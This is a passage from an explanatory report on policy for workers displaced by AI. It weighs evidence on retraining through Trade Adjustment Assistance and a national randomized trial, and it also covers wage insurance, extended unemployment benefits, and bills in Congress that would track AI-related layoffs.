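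People chose whether to retrain, so the courses may not have caused these differences. Someone with savings or a working partner can afford both to study for months and to wait for a secure job. Suppose 40 percent of people who don't retrain become unemployed again. If half of those who retrain have the same risk and the other half are unusually well-organised people with a 20 percent risk, the retrained group averages 30 percent. That 10-point difference would appear even if the courses taught nothing. Self-selection can also make retraining look less effective than it is, because people who quickly find a good job have no reason to take a course.

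### Lenient and strict investigators

Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided this problem by studying Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme that ran from 1962 to 2022. It paid for up to three years of training and extended people's unemployment benefits while they studied. Workers qualified only if a Department of Labor investigator agreed that foreign competition had caused the layoffs at their plant. Some investigators approved more applications than others, and cases within an industry were assigned to them largely by chance, so similar workers could get different decisions.

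The effect of approval can be estimated as:

effect of approval = difference in average earnings ÷ difference in approval rates

Suppose workers with lenient investigators are approved 6 percentage points more often than those with strict ones, and earn an average of $3,000 more over ten years. That difference comes from the 6 in every 100 workers whose approval depended on which investigator they got, so approval raised their ten-year earnings by an average of $3,000 ÷ 0.06, or $50,000.

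Hyman followed about 300,000 workers and found a gain of about that size. Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in earnings while training, but after ten years they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers without approval. About two thirds of the gain came from spending more time in work and one third from higher pay. A simple comparison that ignored the investigators instead showed approved workers earning $964 a year less after training. The department had probably approved more people from badly hit industries, who would have struggled anyway.

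The yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year, except in states where training lasted longer. Hyman suggests that short courses taught skills that soon went out of date. From 2001 to 2007, trainees most often aimed to become computer operators, office clerks, transcribing-machine operators, medical assistants or nursing aides. The first three involve much the same routine office work that software has been taking over, and people who retrain because of AI could also choose jobs that are later automated.

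The $50,000 is the effect of approval, which brought longer benefits as well as training. Other research that Hyman cites found that only 25 to 45 percent of eligible workers took up the programme. Hyman attributes the lasting gains mainly to training, partly because approved workers did not seem to put off looking for work. The programme cost about $10,000 a year for training and $15,000 for extended benefits. Weighing these costs and the lost earnings against the later gains, Hyman estimates an annual return of 0 to 9.1 percent.

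### The national experiment

*Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*, by the research firm Mathematica, reports a less encouraging result from a stronger design. Between November 2011 and April 2013, Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to one of three levels of help. Some could use every service, including federally funded training. Others could get advice from staff but no funded training for 15 months, and the rest could use only basic services such as job listings.

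In surveys covering the first 30 months, people with access to funded training earned an average of $39,528, compared with $43,211 for those offered only advice and basic services. Payroll records covering three years showed a smaller shortfall of about $1,450. Neither difference was statistically significant, and most of the shortfall in the payroll records came early, when many people were studying instead of working.

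The experiment was a weak test of training itself, because many people without access to the federal money paid for courses in other ways. Half of those with access enrolled in training, but so did 41 percent of those offered only advice and basic services. If a course raised a person's earnings by $5,000 a year, those 9 extra trainees in every 100 would raise the group's average by only $450, or about 2 percent. The experiment could easily have missed a gain of that size. For this reason, Wilson (2019) argues in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA* that the study doesn't settle whether training works. Mathematica also calls the evidence inconclusive, but thinks a later gain is unlikely because most trainees had finished their courses well before the study ended.

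Advice from staff had clearer benefits. In the surveys, people who could get it earned $7,100 more over 30 months than those limited to basic services. In payroll records, the difference was $3,300 over three years. They received an average of only 27 more minutes of individual help, which seems little for such a large gain, but they also attended more workshops and were more likely to earn a qualification. Better advice might also make training more useful, since only 41 percent of people with access to funded training who trained for a particular occupation found work in it.

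### Why the results differ

| | Trade Adjustment Assistance | National experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Mainly factory workers who had lost jobs to trade | Job seekers in general, about a quarter of whom had not worked in five years |
| Length of training | Usually up to two years | About 800 hours over 37 weeks |
| Support while training | Extended unemployment benefits | Help with expenses for about one person in five |
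| Follow-up | 10 years | 2.5 to 3 years |
| Result | About $50,000 more in total earnings | No clear gain |

Training lowers earnings at first, so the length of follow-up matters. Thirty months after approval, someone on a two-year course would have had only six months to start making up the $10,000 lost while studying. But courses in the national experiment were much shorter, so a short follow-up can't explain the whole difference. Longer training, income support and steadier work histories probably all contributed to the better results for trade-displaced workers.

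An office worker who loses a long-held job to AI may have more in common with the steadily employed factory workers in Hyman's study than with the average person in the national experiment. This is some reason to hope that long courses would help such office workers, but few of the workers Hyman studied came from office jobs.

### Studying while jobs are scarce

A recession makes training cheaper in one respect, because people give up less pay to study. Suppose a bookkeeper who earned $50,000 a year takes a 40-week course. If the bookkeeper would otherwise have found a similar job after 16 weeks, the bookkeeper gives up 24 weeks of pay, or about $23,000. If a recession would have lengthened the search to 27 weeks, the loss is 13 weeks of pay, or $12,500. Both figures leave out any job search after the course.

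That later search could be long if the job market is still weak. A 2012 evaluation compared people in Trade Adjustment Assistance with similar people on ordinary unemployment benefits and found little gain from the programme. Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* argues that the programme is costly and ineffective and that Congress should let it expire, citing this evaluation and three earlier ones. Hyman points out that the workers in the 2012 study had lost their jobs shortly before the recession that began in 2007. Many of those who trained would have started looking for work during the recession, while the others had a chance to find jobs before it began.

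Someone laid off at the start of a two-year slump could finish a two-year retraining course just as hiring recovers. A six-month course might end before hiring recovers, especially after a deep recession. The national experiment took place when unemployment was still 8 to 9 percent. In their report on it, Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017) say the findings might have been different in a stronger economy.

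Training may also help people leave a depressed local job market. In counties with above-average unemployment, approval for Trade Adjustment Assistance made workers about 28 percentage points more likely to change industry and 20 points more likely to move to another area for work. Leaving would help less in a national recession, when most other areas are also short of jobs.

Funding can run out when more people need training. In 2012, funding for the programmes in the national experiment was at its lowest in more than a decade, and many areas ran out of training money during the study. From 2009 to 2022, Trade Adjustment Assistance spent about $27,000 per participant and no more than about $1 billion in any year. At the same cost per participant, helping all 5 million people in the earlier recession example would take about $135 billion, or $34 billion to $61 billion if 25 to 45 percent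 took part.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old wage and a lower new one:

payment = share covered × (old pay − new pay)

From 2009, Trade Adjustment Assistance offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over as an alternative to training. It covered half the difference between a worker's old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000, as long as the new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year.

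Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared people who lost their jobs just before turning 50, and so were too young for wage insurance, with those who lost them just after. The eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be working during the first two years, and they went back to work about three months sooner on average. Over four years they earned $18,260 (27 percent) more than the younger group, not counting the insurance payments.

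These estimates depend on an adjustment for disability benefits, which also become easier to get at 50 and lead some people to stop working. Hyman and colleagues estimated this effect from workers whose applications for trade assistance had failed. Two years after the job loss, earnings relative to previous pay jumped by 7.0 percentage points at age 50 among approved workers and fell by 7.1 points among rejected ones, so about half of the estimated 14-point effect comes from the adjustment. Evidence from age 55 supports the adjustment. The disability rules ease again at that age but wage insurance does not change, and employment among approved workers fell by about as much as it had among rejected workers at 50.

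The programme seems to have saved public money. For each eligible worker, the government spent about $3,000 on payments and $150 on administration, and gained about $10,800, about half from lower spending on unemployment benefits and the rest from higher tax revenue. The saving might be smaller for people on ordinary benefits, which usually stop after 26 weeks, because the government saves nothing on benefits when someone finds work after theirs have run out.

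### Faster jobs or worse jobs

Wage insurance could encourage occupational downgrading, because the payment is larger when the new job pays less. If the insurance replaces half of lost wages, someone who used to earn $50,000 would receive a total of $40,000 in a $30,000 job and $45,000 in a $40,000 job. Choosing the lower-paid job would then reduce their income by only $5,000, instead of $10,000.

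Hyman and colleagues found no sign that people took lower-paid jobs as a result. In their first full quarter back at work, eligible workers earned about $340 more than ineligible workers, but the margin of error was about $1,230 either way, so the study can't rule out a fall in pay of up to 11 percent. They probably found no drop because people who are out of work for longer tend to get lower offers, so returning sooner made up for being more willing to accept a low wage.

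The study doesn't report whether people moved into more routine occupations, where they could lose the new job to software. Eligible workers were no more likely than others to change industry, although supporters had hoped wage insurance would help people move into growing ones. Wage insurance therefore seems to reduce the losses from long unemployment without doing much for workers whose skills have lost value.

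The results are still useful for judging how wage insurance might work in a recession. Most of the people studied lost their jobs during or soon after the recession of 2007 to 2009, and the effects were similar in counties with high and low unemployment. But fewer than 0.3 percent of people making new unemployment claims were eligible. If millions were eligible, many would compete for the same vacancies, and some would get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other unemployed people. Employers might also offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up part of the difference.

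The rules would matter too. A Canadian trial had only modest effects, partly because participants had to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. More than 40 percent of the eligible American workers who found a job took longer than that, and a recession would make the deadline harder to meet. A $50,000 limit on pay in the new job would exclude an accountant whose pay fell from $90,000 to $60,000.

### Longer unemployment benefits

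Most American states normally pay unemployment benefits for 26 weeks, but people can often claim them for longer in recessions. If job searches last 16 weeks on average and the chance of finding work stays the same each week, about 20 percent of people are still looking when the 26 weeks end. If the average rises to 27 weeks, the share is 38 percent.

Hyman and colleagues put the average benefit at about $5,000 a quarter, or 42 percent of what the trade-displaced workers in their study had earned. An extra 13 weeks of benefits would therefore give someone still out of work up to about $5,000. The money would help them pay rent and buy food, and their spending would also protect other people's jobs by limiting the fall in demand.

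Unemployment benefits could raise or lower later pay. They give people more time to search, which could lead to a better job. Lachowska and colleagues found that losing a well-matched job accounted for more than half of the fall in laid-off workers' hourly pay in Washington State, so workers may gain a lot by waiting for a job that suits their abilities. But people may also search less hard or turn down acceptable jobs while they have benefits. If they stay unemployed for longer as a result, employers may offer them less.

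Turning down jobs probably does less harm in a recession. When many people apply for each vacancy, someone else can usually take a job that one applicant refuses, so total unemployment rises by less than that applicant's extra time out of work.

Longer benefits are more useful to a builder waiting for construction to recover than to a typist, who may spend the extra months looking for jobs that no longer exist. To avoid this, Trade Adjustment Assistance required people to train if they wanted extended benefits.

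Research cited by Hyman and colleagues suggests that each dollar of net public spending on unemployment benefits is worth 40 cents to $1 to the people who receive it. This is low compared with wage insurance, but the estimate leaves out the benefit to other people's jobs, which is greatest in a recession.

### Proposals for AI layoffs

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on AI and jobs introduced in Congress between March 2025 and March 2026. They mainly aim to collect better data and support training, neither of which would directly replace a laid-off worker's income.

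One of them, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), would require employers to report how AI affects their workforce. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced it in November 2025, and it went to a Senate committee. AIP's page tracking the bill, *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, lists no later action. Steven Horsford and two other members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill with the same name in June 2026, according to *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (2026).

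Under the Senate bill, the Department of Labor would collect data on layoffs, hiring, retraining and unfilled jobs that result from AI. It would publish summaries every quarter and an estimate of AI's net effect on jobs every other quarter, according to the law firm Jackson Lewis (2025). The data on hiring and unfilled jobs could help show whether AI is keeping young people out of work, an effect that surveys of displaced workers miss.

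According to Jackson Lewis, only listed companies and federal agencies would have to report at first, though regulators could later add some private companies. This could leave out many affected employers. In Denmark, Bonin and colleagues found that the fall in employment at firms that adopted AI came entirely from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff.

GovAI questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* reports concerns that vague definitions would make the rules hard to enforce. Urwin (2025), in *Is AI Actually Killing Jobs?*, says the bill could also conflict with the Trump administration's support for AI.

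The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending Trade Adjustment Assistance to people who lose jobs to technology or to major changes in government policy. The Department of Labor would keep a list of occupations affected by automation and consider information about each layoff. Like Goldman's method, the list would cover some people who lost their jobs for other reasons. That matters less for a support programme, because a bookkeeper whose firm went bankrupt also has to look for work in a shrinking occupation.

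Basing eligibility on the cause of each layoff would be hard. Investigators for Trade Adjustment Assistance often had to separate the effects of trade from those of automation, and their approval rates varied enough for Hyman to base a study on the differences. A recession would make these decisions harder, since an employer that is both losing sales and installing AI could truthfully give either as the reason for a layoff.
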